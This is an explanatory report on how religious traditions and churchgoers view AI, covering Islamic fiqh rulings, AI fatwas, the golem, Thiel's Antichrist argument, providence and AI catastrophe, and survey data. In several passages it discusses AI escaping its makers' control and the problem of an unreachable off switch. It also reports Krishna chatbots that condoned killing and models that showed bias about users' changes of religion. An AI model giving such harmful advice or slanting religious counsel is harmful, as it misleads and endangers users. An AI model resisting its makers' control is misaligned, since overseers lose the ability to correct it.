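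This belief makes spiritual laziness the main danger, and it leaves plenty of room for enthusiasm about AI. Bednar says AI is one of the means by which God is hastening his work. When the church released an AI search tool for its handbook, the Salt Lake Tribune (2025) described the faith as one "with a history of techno-optimism". Another apostle, Gerrit Gong, wants a standard test of whether AI models portray religions accurately. In March 2026 the apostle Quentin Cook told students that civilization depends on people of deep faith and moral courage, and that he wanted them to use technology "as a servant, not a master" (The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, 2026). He was talking about truth and deception, not about AI that resists its makers.

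### Muslims

The nearest thing to an international Muslim ruling comes from the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of scholars of the 57-state Organization of Islamic Cooperation. *Fiqh* is Islamic jurisprudence. Governments, banks and muftis (scholars qualified to give legal opinions) pay attention to the academy's resolutions, but individual Muslims may follow other scholars, and Shia Muslims have their own senior jurists.

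The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's scholars adopted *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) in Doha in May 2025. They ruled that developing and using AI is permissible by default, on six conditions. The AI's purpose, funding and outcomes must be lawful. It must bring benefit and prevent harm, not insult religions, protect information, rights and freedoms, and not threaten the security of individuals, society or the nation. Those who use it must be honest and transparent.

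Two ideas help to explain this approach. The Quran describes human beings as God's trustees on earth, so they may use its resources but must account for what they do. Jurists also hold that only sane adults who can understand God's commands are responsible for obeying them. A machine cannot be responsible in this way, so responsibility falls on the people who make, sell and use it. If an Islamic bank's software breaks the ban on interest, the bank cannot blame the software. This is a real danger, and a columnist in The National (2025) complained about credit-scoring models trained on interest-based lending.

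Because the academy starts from permission, anyone who wants to forbid an AI system has to show which condition it breaks. Paolo Benanti, the Vatican adviser, put the burden on the builders of superintelligence, who must first establish that it is safe. But the academy's conditions cover development as well as use, so a jurist could easily argue that a system its makers cannot control fails to prevent harm and threatens society's security. The scholars did not make that argument or mention superintelligence.

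They also recommended studying whether the law could grant AI legal personality, which the American evangelicals had rejected outright in 2019. Their openness is less surprising given that jurists commonly accept companies as legal persons for purposes of property and debt without supposing that a company has a soul. The practical risk is that a developer could use this status to shift liability onto a machine that owns nothing.

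In March 2025, 53 member countries of ICESCO, the Islamic world's educational and scientific organization, approved its *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026).

### Jews

Judaism has no central authority either, and each movement decides for itself. Reform rabbis have drawn up guidelines on AI, according to Deseret News. In 2019, the Conservative movement's Committee on Jewish Law and Standards approved a legal opinion by Rabbi Daniel Nevins on questions such as who is liable when an autonomous machine breaks Jewish law. Orthodox Jews usually take such questions to individual rabbis, whose authority rests on their learning and reputation.

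Jews discussed artificial people long before AI existed. In the Talmud, the main collection of rabbinic law and argument, the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to him, gets no reply and tells him to return to dust. Later writers called such a creature a golem. In the early eighteenth century, Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi concluded that a golem could not count toward the ten men needed for public prayer.

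The Talmud does not condemn Rava for making the man, but his ability was limited, since the man could not speak. A chatbot would have passed Zeira's test by answering him, so anyone who wants to distinguish people from made things now needs a reason other than speech.

The folk tales are closer to modern fears about AI. In a version that Jacob Grimm published in 1808, a golem grows a little every day, and its maker can destroy it by rubbing out a letter on its forehead. One man lets his golem grow until he can't reach the letter. He orders it to pull off his boots and erases the letter as it bends down, but the falling clay crushes him. Engineers who work on AI control have the same problem, because an off switch is useless if nobody can reach it safely when they need it. As a folk tale, though, the story has no religious authority.

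### Buddhists and Hindus

No single authority can speak for all Buddhists or all Hindus. Monastic councils, temples and teaching lineages can set rules for their own followers, but the best-known contributions on AI come from individual philosophers, monks and programmers.

Buddhist teaching denies that people have a permanent self or soul, so a Buddhist cannot dismiss AI for lacking one. It describes a person as a changing combination of body, feelings, perceptions, mental habits and consciousness. In talks with scientists in 1987, the Dalai Lama did not rule out that a stream of consciousness might enter a computer. For Buddhists, the question that matters is whether a being can suffer. This raises a danger that most Christian writers leave out, that people might create machines that suffer and then mistreat them.

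The other important concept is intention, which the Buddha taught makes an act morally significant. He also taught that greed, hatred and delusion lie at the root of harmful acts. An app designed to keep a teenager scrolling feeds craving even if nothing on it is false. These teachings explain a good deal about companies that race each other, but less about accidents caused by well-meaning people. Buddhists also have a particular reason to fear human extinction, because they regard human birth as a rare chance to reach enlightenment.

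Some Hindu philosophers would find very capable AI less puzzling than Leo does. In Samkhya, one of the classical schools, the intellect is part of the material world, and consciousness is separate and witnesses it. On this view, a machine could reason better than any human without being conscious, which is roughly what many engineers expect.

Hindu ethics is also about each person's duty, and a machine has no duty of its own. The danger is that people will hand over to machines decisions that were theirs to make. The myth of Bhasmasura illustrates loss of control. The god Shiva grants the demon Bhasmasura the power to turn anyone to ash by touching their head. The demon immediately tries it on Shiva, and the god Vishnu has to trick him into touching his own head. Indians still use the name for a creation that turns on its creator.

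### May a machine give a ruling or spiritual counsel?

Most of these traditions answer "no" or "not by itself". We can see how far their reasons differ if we imagine a chatbot that never made a mistake about a religion's teachings.

| Tradition | What a machine may do | Would perfect accuracy be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| **Orthodox** | Explain teachings and rites | No, because confession is a sacrament |
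| **Latter-day Saint** | Research, edit, translate, search the handbook | No, because each person must seek inspiration |
| **Muslim** | Gather texts and precedents for a mufti | It would weaken the objection, but someone must still answer for the ruling |
| **Jewish** | Find sources and arguments | Probably not, because human scholars decide the law |
| **Buddhist** | Preach, in at least one temple | Perhaps |
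| **Hindu** | Recite scripture and perform some rites | For information, yes; for initiation by a teacher, no |

Orthodox Christians believe that God forgives sins through a sacrament that a priest administers, so an AI cannot replace confession, however good its advice. Legoyda, in www1.ru's *Neural networks will not replace a priest* (2026), accepts AI as an auxiliary tool but excludes it from sacraments and confession. Archbishop Elpidophoros of America, quoted in iefimerida's *Αρχιεπίσκοπος Αμερικής Ελπιδοφόρος* (2026), said that AI can compose the words of a prayer but cannot pray. Neither man objects to a machine that answers factual questions. According to Eurasia Review, one developer has built LOGOS, an Orthodox chatbot that he says was never meant to replace spiritual guidance.

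For Muslims, the issue is who answers for a fatwa, a scholar's opinion on a point of Islamic law. The fourteenth-century jurist Ibn al-Qayyim described muftis, who issue fatwas, as signing on God's behalf, and a program cannot be held accountable for a fatwa. Koutoub Sano, secretary general of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, told a workshop in Singapore that AI could speed up research and connect legal maxims to new situations, but only with scholarly oversight (*Secretary General Emphasizes Importance of Harnessing AI in Contemporary Fatwa Issuance*, 2025). *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas*, a guide from the Malaysian university UMK, likewise allows AI to support a mufti but never to take over his authority.

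This leaves a lot of room for automation, and officials are exploring it. In August 2025 the head of the United Arab Emirates' Islamic affairs authority and Egypt's grand mufti discussed AI tools for issuing rulings, according to TechNave's *UAE and Egypt explore AI to modernise fatwa delivery* (2025). Oversight is the weak point, because a mufti who approves two hundred machine drafts a day is accountable for all of them but may not have thought about any. Jana (2026), in *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning*, notes that many Muslims also increasingly ask chatbots questions they once reserved for scholars.

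A story in the Talmud bears directly on whether a perfectly accurate AI could decide questions of Jewish law. In a dispute over the purity of an oven, a voice from heaven announces that Rabbi Eliezer is right. Rabbi Joshua replies that the Torah "is not in heaven", and the law follows the majority of the sages instead. On this reasoning, a ruling gets its authority from human scholars arguing it out, so even a very accurate program would be unlikely to settle a question of law.

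Buddhists have the least reason to reject a machine as a religious teacher. Since 2019 the Kodaiji temple in Kyoto has had a robot called Mindar that preaches on the Heart Sutra. Tensho Goto, a senior monk there, told reporters that Buddhism is about following the Buddha's path rather than believing in a God, so it didn't matter if a machine represented it. Other Buddhists would object that students need a teacher who has followed the path and can tell when they are fooling themselves.

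In India, programmers have released chatbots that answer in the voice of the god Krishna, as he speaks in the Bhagavad Gita. Reporters found in 2023 that some of them condoned killing as a matter of duty. Krishna does urge a warrior to fight in the Gita, but he is addressing one man whose situation he knows. These chatbots gave that advice to anyone, a mistake that a living teacher is supposed to prevent.

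Existing chatbots are far from neutral on religion. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested how twenty models responded to a user who had always belonged to one religion and felt drawn to another. The study covered switches in both directions between every two of 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics, which made 182 switches and 3,640 answers. Another model scored each answer from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging), and its scores agreed closely with those of six human raters on a sample.

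The models were not even-handed about changes of religion. If they were, they would encourage a move from Islam to Buddhism about as much as the reverse. On average, they favored becoming Catholic, Bahá'í or Sikh over leaving those faiths, and favored leaving atheism, agnosticism and the Jehovah's Witnesses over joining them. Some of this may be fair, since a few religions do not seek converts. Anthropic's models tended to discourage any change, while most others encouraged whatever the user proposed.

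Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often told users that they could blend the two faiths. This is a theological position that a strict Muslim or evangelical would consider false, but a user might take it for friendly, neutral advice. PBS News reported in *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (2026) that companies have begun to ask clergy for moral guidance. However, no panel of clergy could agree on whether the two faiths can be blended.

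### Catastrophic risk, and what English-language sources miss

Kirill is the only one of these leaders who has spoken at length about AI escaping control. Neither the Latter-day Saint rules nor the fiqh academy's resolution deals with it, and Bartholomew's warnings are about dehumanization. OrthoChristian's *Orthodox and Catholic bishops say AI cannot replace human relationships* (2026) reports that bishops meeting in Toronto also focused on relationships, moral judgment and spiritual life.

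One reason for this silence is that religious authorities mostly answer the questions their members bring. A bishop asks whether he may use a chatbot to write a talk, and a bank asks whether its software is lawful. Hardly anyone asks religious leaders how to contain a superintelligence, so their silence is weak evidence that they think the danger is unreal. Jews and Hindus had stories about creations out of control, such as the golem and Bhasmasura, long before computers, so their scholars could take up the idea without borrowing it from Silicon Valley.

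The other difficulty is that English sources cover some religious groups much better than others. Orthodox Christians outnumber Latter-day Saints by more than ten to one, but the Latter-day Saints have a headquarters in Utah, a press office, a newspaper and a university, all publishing in English. Anyone who reads only English will know the Latter-day Saints' four rules well but may miss the Russian synod's decision. The English text of the fiqh academy's resolution is dated more than six months after the Doha session. Much of the English coverage comes from outlets with a stake in the subject, such as Ukrainian media reporting on Moscow.

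American institutions also shape the research. Israelsen and colleagues work mostly at Brigham Young University, which the Latter-day Saint church owns, and they took their Christian and unaffiliated categories from an American survey. Their list of 14 groups includes Latter-day Saints but not Eastern Orthodoxy, which they left out so that Christian denominations would not weigh too heavily. The choice is defensible, but it means the study doesn't cover how chatbots advise members of one of the largest Christian traditions.

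Even work about the United States can be hard to find in English. *The Reality of Fatwa in the United States* (Abouseif, 2025), a 42-page paper on how American Muslims get religious rulings in the age of AI, was written in Arabic for a conference in Cairo.

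## How do Christians fit an AI catastrophe into their beliefs about God and the end of the world?

Patriarch Kirill has told Russians that Christians do not fear the end of the world. He has also said, while warning about AI, that the Apocalypse has never seemed so close. Christian teaching supports both attitudes, since it promises that history will end well but that terrible things will happen first.

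Christians who hear that AI could kill everyone tend to reason in one of four ways. Some think AI is fulfilling prophecy, while others trust that God will not let a machine end humanity. A third group calls superintelligence an idol that nobody should build, and a fourth says people must take precautions because God made them responsible for the world.

### The beliefs

The Book of Revelation, the last in the Bible, is a series of visions that a man named John recorded for churches in the Roman Empire. In chapter 13, a beast gains power over every nation. A second beast makes a statue of the first one speak, and those who refuse to worship it die. Everyone must take a mark on the right hand or forehead, and nobody can buy or sell without this "mark of the beast". Later, armies gather at Armageddon, Christ defeats the beast, and a New Jerusalem comes down from heaven.

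The word "Antichrist" comes from the letters of John, who uses it for people who deny Christ, and it does not appear in Revelation. Later Christians combined these deniers with the beast of Revelation and the "lawless one" of the Second Letter to the Thessalonians to form a single enemy who will rule before the Second Coming, when Christ returns to judge the living and the dead. In Second Thessalonians, something is holding the lawless one back for now. Theologians call this restrainer by its Greek name, the *katechon*, and an essay from USC Dornsife points out that Paul never explains what it is.

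Providence is God's government of history. Christians who believe in it hold that people act freely but cannot defeat God's purposes in the end.

Christians disagree about how literally to take the Book of Revelation. Many read the beast as a symbol of the Roman Empire and of later states that repeat its persecution. Many American evangelicals expect the events to happen more or less as John describes them, and the *Left Behind* novels presented that view to millions of readers.

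### AI as the fulfillment of prophecy

Joseph Hutchinson, a 74-year-old Baptist pastor in Orangeburg, South Carolina, answered his members' questions about AI with a sermon that began with Revelation and explained how AI would fit into the end times. "AI wants to be God," he told a congregation of about 150, as Higgins reported in *AI Has a God Problem* (2026) for The Wall Street Journal. In roughly fifty years of preaching, he had never heard as much anxiety about anything as he was hearing about AI, including wars and the economy.

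Hutchinson also said that when people see others predicting doom, more of them decide that the preacher and the Bible must have been right. They thus take warnings from AI researchers as evidence for prophecy. But a war or a plague would be just as good evidence, and Christians have a poor record of recognizing the Antichrist. They have given the name to the medieval emperor Frederick II, Peter the Great and Mussolini, according to Arc Magazine, and Britain's rulers gave it to Napoleon. Word on Fire's *Slouching Toward Silicon Valley?* (2026) adds Barack Obama and Donald Trump. This way of reading prophecy has picked the wrong person for nearly eight centuries, so it deserves little confidence when applied to AI.

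AI matches some details of Revelation 13 better than Napoleon did. A talking statue is no longer hard to imagine, and software could now stop a person from buying or selling. But the chapter describes a tyrant who demands worship and so needs living subjects. A preacher who follows it closely has more reason to fear digital payments than a laboratory accident, so his congregation could be terrified of AI without ever considering that its makers might lose control of it.

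Belief in prophecy could also make resistance seem pointless, because nobody can cancel what God has foretold. But that conclusion depends on knowing that AI is the beast of Revelation and that the time has come, and Jesus says in Matthew's Gospel that no one knows the day or the hour. Revelation also warns believers not to take the mark of the beast, whatever everyone else does. A fatalist could more plausibly refuse the mark personally but see no point in political action, such as writing to Congress. Higgins found signs of the opposite, and one person he quoted said that churches are very good at helping frightened people speak up for their communities.

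### Peter Thiel and the Antichrist

Peter Thiel starts from the same prophecies and concludes that the people warning about AI are the ones to fear. Thiel is a Protestant investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments. He set out the argument in an interview recorded in October 2024, Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now*. It has four main steps:

1. Two novelists of the early twentieth century, Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, imagined an Antichrist who takes over the world, but never explained why people would submit to him.
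2. Since 1945 there has been an explanation. People know that weapons could destroy everything, so a leader who talked constantly about Armageddon could frighten them into accepting a world state. His slogan would be "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's First Letter to the Thessalonians.
3. Controlling AI everywhere would require such a state, because someone would have to monitor every keystroke to stop people from programming it.
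4. Everyone already worries about catastrophe and hardly anyone worries about world government, so people should worry more about world government.

Thiel calls technologies such as AI dangerous, but thinks a society without growth would be more dangerous because people would fight over existing resources. He also suggests that a world state might fail to control AI, in which case humanity would get the Antichrist first and Armageddon afterwards.

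He has since given lectures on the subject in San Francisco, Paris, Rome and Nashville. In San Francisco he said that the modern Antichrist is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", according to Reason (2025). He named the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as the Antichrist's legionnaires. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, explains that Thiel regards such people as unwitting helpers who build the institutions a tyrant would later use. Thiel has also reached a wider audience in print. The first of his two essays on the subject for *First Things* was the magazine's second most popular article of 2025, according to Farrow in *Corrupting the Katechon*.

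According to the National Catholic Reporter, Peter Thiel told an audience in Aspen in June 2026 that Pope Leo was "working for the Chinese Communists", since his encyclical might influence American officials but not Chinese ones. In Nashville that autumn, Thiel said Leo had taken up AI to distract people from the Church's sex abuse scandals (Tuddenham, 2026, *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*). But the Vatican issued its first pledge on AI five years before Leo became pope, which weakens this claim.

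Thiel is right that frightened people accept surveillance they would otherwise refuse. But a tyrant can exploit a real danger as easily as an imaginary one, so this is not evidence for or against Yudkowsky's view. The neglect of a danger also doesn't show that it is greater than the others.

Thiel's argument depends on the claim that controlling AI requires a world state. International inspectors have visited nuclear plants for decades without becoming a world government, though a few countries have cheated. Training the most advanced AI also takes enormous data centers, which are far easier to monitor than keyboards. His argument would be more plausible if training became cheap enough to do at home. His objections also leave no acceptable way to slow down, because he says that China wins if only America slows, and that the two countries would be building the Antichrist's institutions if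 they agreed to slow together.

He also overlooks the possibility that AI itself could make someone ruler of the world. A government or company that controlled a superintelligence might not need to frighten anyone into submission. A treaty that kept everyone from building one would then protect against the tyranny he fears.

### How theologians answer Thiel

One objection to Thiel's account of the Antichrist is that it doesn't fit the biblical text. Paul calls the enemy the lawless one, whereas Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I* observes that Thiel's enemy is an excess of law. John's test for an Antichrist is what a person believes about Christ, and Solovyov kept that test in the story that Thiel admires. Lichtenberg recounts how its Antichrist, a humanitarian who has won over most Christian leaders, gives himself away when an Orthodox elder asks him what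 he believes about Christ and he cannot answer. By that test, inspecting AI companies has no bearing on whether an official is an Antichrist.

Wolfgang Palaver, the Austrian theologian who first introduced Thiel to the ideas of the German jurist Carl Schmitt, objects to Thiel's interest in the restrainer. Schmitt believed that a Christian empire could hold back the Antichrist, and he preferred rival empires to a single world order. *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!* (Palaver, 2025) warns that treating an empire as the restrainer, or katechon, gives a political power a holiness that belongs only to God. The Russian forum that called the invasion of Ukraine a holy war also described Russia as the katechon. Palaver acknowledges that Thiel sees how easily a restrainer can turn into an Antichrist, but thinks Thiel still longs too much for a Christian statesman. Palaver hopes instead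 for nations that give up some sovereignty without merging into one state, an option Thiel hardly considers.

The Jesuit Antonio Spadaro takes the warning about peace more seriously. In *Peter Thiel in Rome* (2026), he agrees that people can use the word "peace" to hide injustice and that technology could become a means of total control. But he argues that Thiel's remedies, faster technology and competition between powers, make total control more likely and suit a man who sells surveillance systems. Thiel's financial interest is a reason to check his argument carefully, though it doesn't refute it.

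In *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, a Baptist News Global report on the Nashville lectures, Smiley (2026) turned the accusation on Thiel himself. Smiley pointed to his extreme wealth and influence, his technology that helps states watch their citizens, and his belief that he knows what will save civilization. This works better as a parody than as an argument, because the description could fit many people.

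Some evangelicals are friendlier to Thiel. *AI, the Antichrist, and the Battle for Authority in the Digital Age* (2026), a commentary in the conservative Family Research Council's Washington Stand, disagrees with him on some points but refuses to side with the people protesting against him in Rome.

The most serious practical harm is the damage to debate. A Christian who believes that a treaty on AI serves the Antichrist cannot accept it, however good its terms, whereas Christians who disagree about it for other reasons can compare the evidence and perhaps compromise.

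### Will God prevent human extinction?

According to the argument from providence, AI cannot kill everyone. Christ will return to judge the living as well as the dead, so some people must be alive when he comes. A Christian who takes the creeds literally has good reason to accept this. But it offers little comfort, because a disaster that killed 99.9 percent of humanity would still leave about eight million people to see Christ return. He might also return in the middle of a catastrophe that people had caused.

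Belief in providence doesn't rule out an AI catastrophe, since Christians also believed in providence when the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe. Nor do Christians usually treat God's care as a substitute for their own. When the devil invites Jesus to jump from the top of the Temple because angels will catch him, Jesus replies that one must not put God to the test. Building a machine that might kill billions, confident that God will step in, looks much like putting God to the test.

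The evangelical signers of the 2019 statement on AI came close to the argument from providence when they wrote that nothing people create can defeat God's plan. But when Evangelicals Now asked British Christian thinkers about an AI takeover in September 2026, they mostly gave other reasons for their views. Mike Jackson, a Baptist minister, came closest to the argument. Like Pope Leo, he compared AI to the Tower of Babel, and he found hope in that story because God still had plans for humanity.

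Gavin Merrifield, the head of Christians in Science, suspected that AI companies were calling for caution because their share prices looked shaky. He added that people outside the companies had been asking for caution for years, which is a reason to take the warning seriously whatever the companies' motives. John Wyatt thought fears of human extinction were "overblown" but that powerful AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially if evil people use them.

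David Watts, a biophysicist, was the boldest skeptic. He called the inevitability of superintelligence a myth that depends on a materialist worldview. He also argued that robots need electricity while humans do not, and that superintelligent robots would probably split into factions and destroy one another. But fighting between those factions would be very dangerous for the people living among them, and although humanity survived for millennia without electricity, it had far fewer people to feed.

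### Superintelligence as an idol

The idolatry argument doesn't depend on how likely a disaster is. If building a superintelligence means trying to make a god, Christians should oppose it even if the chance of disaster is one in a million, just as they would refuse to worship a harmless statue.

Some people in the AI industry use religious language that makes it easy to accuse them of trying to build a god. The head of one AI company told The New York Times that people in San Francisco say matter-of-factly that they want to build a "machine God", according to Creative Good (2026). At a mansion where AI enthusiasts meet, a founder wondered whether the Vatican might use AI to "create a New Jerusalem", the city described at the end of Revelation. Crisis Magazine's *The New AI Religion* (2026), a conservative Catholic podcast episode, also discussed the idea that Silicon Valley is building a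 god.

But the idolatry argument applies only where people worship AI. An engineer who wants a superintelligence to cure cancer, and would never pray to it, is not making an idol in any ordinary sense, yet his system could still escape his control. Christians could reasonably answer that trusting a machine to abolish death is a kind of worship, but then the argument depends on the engineer's state of mind, which a regulator cannot inspect.

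In *Religion And Rogue AI* (2026), James McGrath, a New Testament scholar who blogs as religionprof, is mainly concerned that people will treat their own handiwork as divine, not that AI will become sentient and rebel. He uses this concern to turn attention away from loss of control, and it gives nobody a reason to stop building AI.

The Bible also mocks idols for being powerless. Jeremiah compares them to scarecrows and tells the Israelites not to fear them, since they can do neither harm nor good. That lesson is wrong for AI, which is dangerous because it works, so a preacher who calls AI an idol has to add that, unlike a statue, it can act.

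### Is belief in superintelligence itself a religion?

Critics often say that the AI industry has a religion of its own. Paolo Benanti, the friar who advises the Vatican, wrote in The Wall Street Journal that "a new priesthood" had emerged in Silicon Valley (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Pope's encyclical injects religion into AI debate*, 2026). The Christian Century's *The price of AI's techno-religious promises* lists the environment and workers among this faith's sacrifices. Thiel makes a similar charge against effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money and effort into AI safety, saying it has "brainwashed" many of the people working on AI.

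The expected arrival of superintelligence resembles Christian beliefs about the end of the world. Believers in superintelligence expect a being far greater than humans to arrive soon, bring either paradise or destruction, and divide history in two. Some organize their careers around its arrival.

A group whose members find meaning and friendship in a shared expectation may be slow to notice evidence against it, and may ask others to give up too much for it. Outsiders should keep this in mind when they check the group's forecasts, and they should check optimists' forecasts just as carefully.

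The resemblance doesn't show whether the forecasts are true. J. Robert Oppenheimer later said that he thought of a line from the Bhagavad Gita when he watched the first atomic bomb explode, but that didn't make the bomb any less real. Forecasts about AI can also be publicly shown to be wrong, unlike most doctrines. If AI systems stopped improving for ten years, or researchers found a reliable way to control them, most people who fear a catastrophe would have to change their minds.

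Pessimists and enthusiasts also want different things. Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to be powerful but wants nobody to build it, so he regards it more like an approaching asteroid than a god.

If resembling a religion discredited a belief, Christians who compare AI enthusiasm to a religion would be discrediting their own beliefs too. They usually mean that AI enthusiasts have put their faith in the wrong thing. The comparison alone doesn't show this, so they also have to argue about what AI can and cannot do for people.

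### Taking precautions when the end is certain

Believing that history has a certain ending might make precautions seem unnecessary, a problem the early Church also faced. On Palaver's preferred reading, the Second Letter to the Thessalonians tells Christians to get back to work because they were so sure Christ was about to return that they had stopped taking care of their ordinary lives.

Christians who see themselves as stewards of creation have reason to try to prevent an AI catastrophe, just as a doctor who believes in the resurrection still treats her patients. They don't know when the end will come, and they believe that each person who dies in a preventable disaster before then matters to God.

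This view lets Christians take a danger seriously without deciding whether it is the Apocalypse, and lets them support imperfect governments. Palaver cites the German pastor Dietrich Bonhoeffer, whom the Nazis executed. Bonhoeffer taught that the restrainer is "not God" and "not without guilt", but that God uses it to save the world from falling apart. By that reasoning, an international AI inspectorate could deserve Christians' support even if it were clumsy and self-interested, provided nobody treated it as holy.

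Stewardship does not settle how much caution is enough. In one of Jesus's parables, a master punishes the servant who buried his money out of fear and rewards those who traded with theirs. Thiel could quote it in favor of building AI faster. In *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (2026), Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, also leans toward using the technology, in which he sees great opportunities. He writes, "We must shape AI before it shapes us," which assumes that people will still be able to shape it.

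The parable of the talents fits most uses of AI well, because a church that tries a translation program and dislikes it can stop using it. It fits superintelligence badly because the servants risked money that their master could afford to lose, whereas a company that lost control of a superintelligence would have risked billions of lives that were not its own, with no chance to try again.

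## Are religious people more worried about AI than others?

Christian teaching gives believers reasons both to fear AI and to stay calm about it, so theology alone doesn't show what churchgoers think. Pollsters have surveyed churchgoers, mostly in the United States and mostly about AI in sermons and Bible study. Only a few surveys compare religious people with everyone else, and their results conflict on who is more worried.

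### How worried Americans are in general

A religious group's level of concern about AI is hard to interpret without a national figure for comparison. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 US adults, who were asked in June 2025 how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Fifty percent were more concerned than excited, 10 percent were more excited than concerned, and 38 percent felt both equally. Pew, which is nonpartisan, recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, so nearly every adult has a chance of taking part. A year later, Pew put the same question to 3,488 adults, and 52 percent were more concerned than excited, up from 37 percent in 2021.

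Many Americans worry about what AI does to people. Kennedy and colleagues found that 57 percent rated AI's risks to society as high. Asked to explain why in their own words, these people most often said that AI would weaken human skills and connections. In a May 2026 poll for Elon University, 69 percent expected AI to weaken the bonds between people, and 64 percent thought it would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks (Rainie and Anderson 2026, *Human Purpose in Peril*). Pope Leo and the Southern Baptists have similar concerns, so a churchgoer who shares them may simply agree with most of the country.

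Party makes almost no difference to this general worry. According to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025, although they differed widely on whether they trusted the United States to regulate it. American churchgoers lean Republican, which shouldn't affect how worried they are in general but could affect their answers about regulation.

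### What churchgoers and pastors told Lifeway

Lifeway Research, the research arm of the Southern Baptists' publisher, ran two surveys in September 2025. *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* reports the answers of 1,200 Americans who call themselves Protestant or nondenominational and go to services at least once a month, surveyed online from September 2 to 7. Thirty percent strongly agreed and 31 percent somewhat agreed with the statement "I am concerned about AI's influence on Christianity," which gives the widely quoted figure of 61 percent. Twenty-eight percent disagreed, and the rest weren't sure.

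Sixty-seven percent of churchgoers with evangelical beliefs were concerned, compared with 55 percent of those without. Lifeway Research counts people as holding evangelical beliefs only if they strongly agree that the Bible is their highest authority, that they should encourage non-Christians to trust in Jesus, that only his death could remove the penalty of their sin, and that only those who trust in him alone are saved. The gap could well have a religious cause, since people who think salvation depends on believing the right things have good reason to mind if a chatbot gets those things wrong.

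The gap between evangelicals and others could also have other causes. Churchgoers with some college education were more concerned (67 percent) than those with a bachelor's degree (56 percent), a difference almost as large as the evangelical gap. Lifeway compared the groups one trait at a time, so its results don't show how much of the evangelical gap would remain among people with the same schooling.

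Everyone in Lifeway's sample goes to church, so the survey can show that some churchgoers are more concerned than others, but not that churchgoers are more concerned than people who don't go. Comparing Lifeway's 61 percent with Pew's 50 percent doesn't show that Protestants worry more either, because the two questions covered different subjects and only Pew's let respondents choose "equally concerned and excited."

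Churchgoers' concern about AI also doesn't necessarily mean they want to hear sermons about it. Forty-two percent told Lifeway Research that they would value a sermon on applying biblical principles to AI, and 43 percent said they would not. At least 19 percent must therefore be concerned about AI's influence on Christianity without having said they would value such a sermon. Churchgoers were also almost evenly split on whether a pastor may use AI to help prepare a sermon, with 44 percent seeing nothing wrong with it and 43 percent disagreeing.

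For its other survey, Lifeway Research's *Pastors’ Views on Artificial Intelligence*, interviewers telephoned 1,003 Protestant pastors. Ten percent regularly used AI for ministry and another 32 percent were experimenting with it, while 18 percent were deliberately avoiding it and 20 percent were ignoring it. Lifeway then read out a list of possible concerns about using AI in ministry, and pastors could choose as many as they liked:

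| Concern | Pastors who chose it |
|---|---|
| AI text must be edited on the assumption that it contains errors | 84% |
| It is hard to ensure that AI uses only reliable sources | 81% |
| The programming may be biased | 76% |
| Users don't disclose that AI helped them | 62% |
| AI content taken from other sources is plagiarism | 59% |
| God has always shared his word through people, and AI isn't a person | 55% |

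Scott McConnell, who directs Lifeway's research, said in Religion Unplugged's *Young Urban Pastors More Likely To Use AI* that pastors were most concerned about whether AI's information can be trusted. The survey's answer choices did not include human extinction. That is reasonable in a survey about ministry, but it means the figures are not evidence of what pastors think about AI safety.

### Worry about AI in church is not worry about AI safety

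A deacon might be furious to learn that a chatbot wrote Sunday's sermon, yet want companies to quickly build a superintelligence that could cure cancer, which he would see as a gift from God. His daughter might let a chatbot draft the notes for her Bible study, yet want the government to halt the most advanced AI projects because she thinks they could kill everyone. Both sets of views are consistent, but Lifeway's question about Christianity would probably count him as concerned and her as unconcerned, while a question about losing control of AI would do the reverse.

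The two worries should even move in opposite directions as AI improves. The concerns pastors chose most often, errors and unreliable sources, will shrink if chatbots become more accurate, but more capable systems would be more dangerous if their makers lost control of them. The same progress could therefore reasonably make a pastor more comfortable with AI and an AI safety researcher more alarmed.

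Public resistance to AI in religion also extends beyond believers. Kennedy and colleagues found that 73 percent of all US adults wanted AI to play no role in advising people about their faith in God. Some are presumably devout people protecting something sacred, and others may just find the idea silly.

### Surveys that compare believers with other people

Rasmussen Reports, a polling firm, and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, surveyed 1,067 likely voters from April 30 to May 4, 2025. The pollsters said that AI was becoming a much more important part of the economy and society, then asked, "How concerned are you about AI?" They also asked whether AI would be used more to empower or control individuals over the next decade, and whether respondents would support a law requiring developers to design AI to protect constitutional rights. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence*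 gives the answers by religion. The table combines "very" and "somewhat" concerned, and "strongly" and "somewhat" support.

| | Voters interviewed | Concerned about AI | Expect AI to control people | Support a law on AI and rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evangelical** | 189 | 69% | 45% | 78% |
| **Protestant** | 211 | 77% | 41% | 83% |
| **Catholic** | 256 | 73% | 42% | 79% |
| **Jewish** | 56 | 70% | 44% | 80% |
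| **Atheist** | 90 | 71% | 50% | 84% |
| **All voters** | 1,067 | 72% | 42% | 77% |

Atheists and Catholics were about equally concerned. The largest gap in general concern was between evangelicals and other Protestants, with evangelicals less concerned. But with only about 200 people in each group, chance could easily produce an eight-point gap. Of the two groups combined, 73 percent were concerned, almost the same as for all voters. There were also 16 Muslims, too few for a meaningful percentage.

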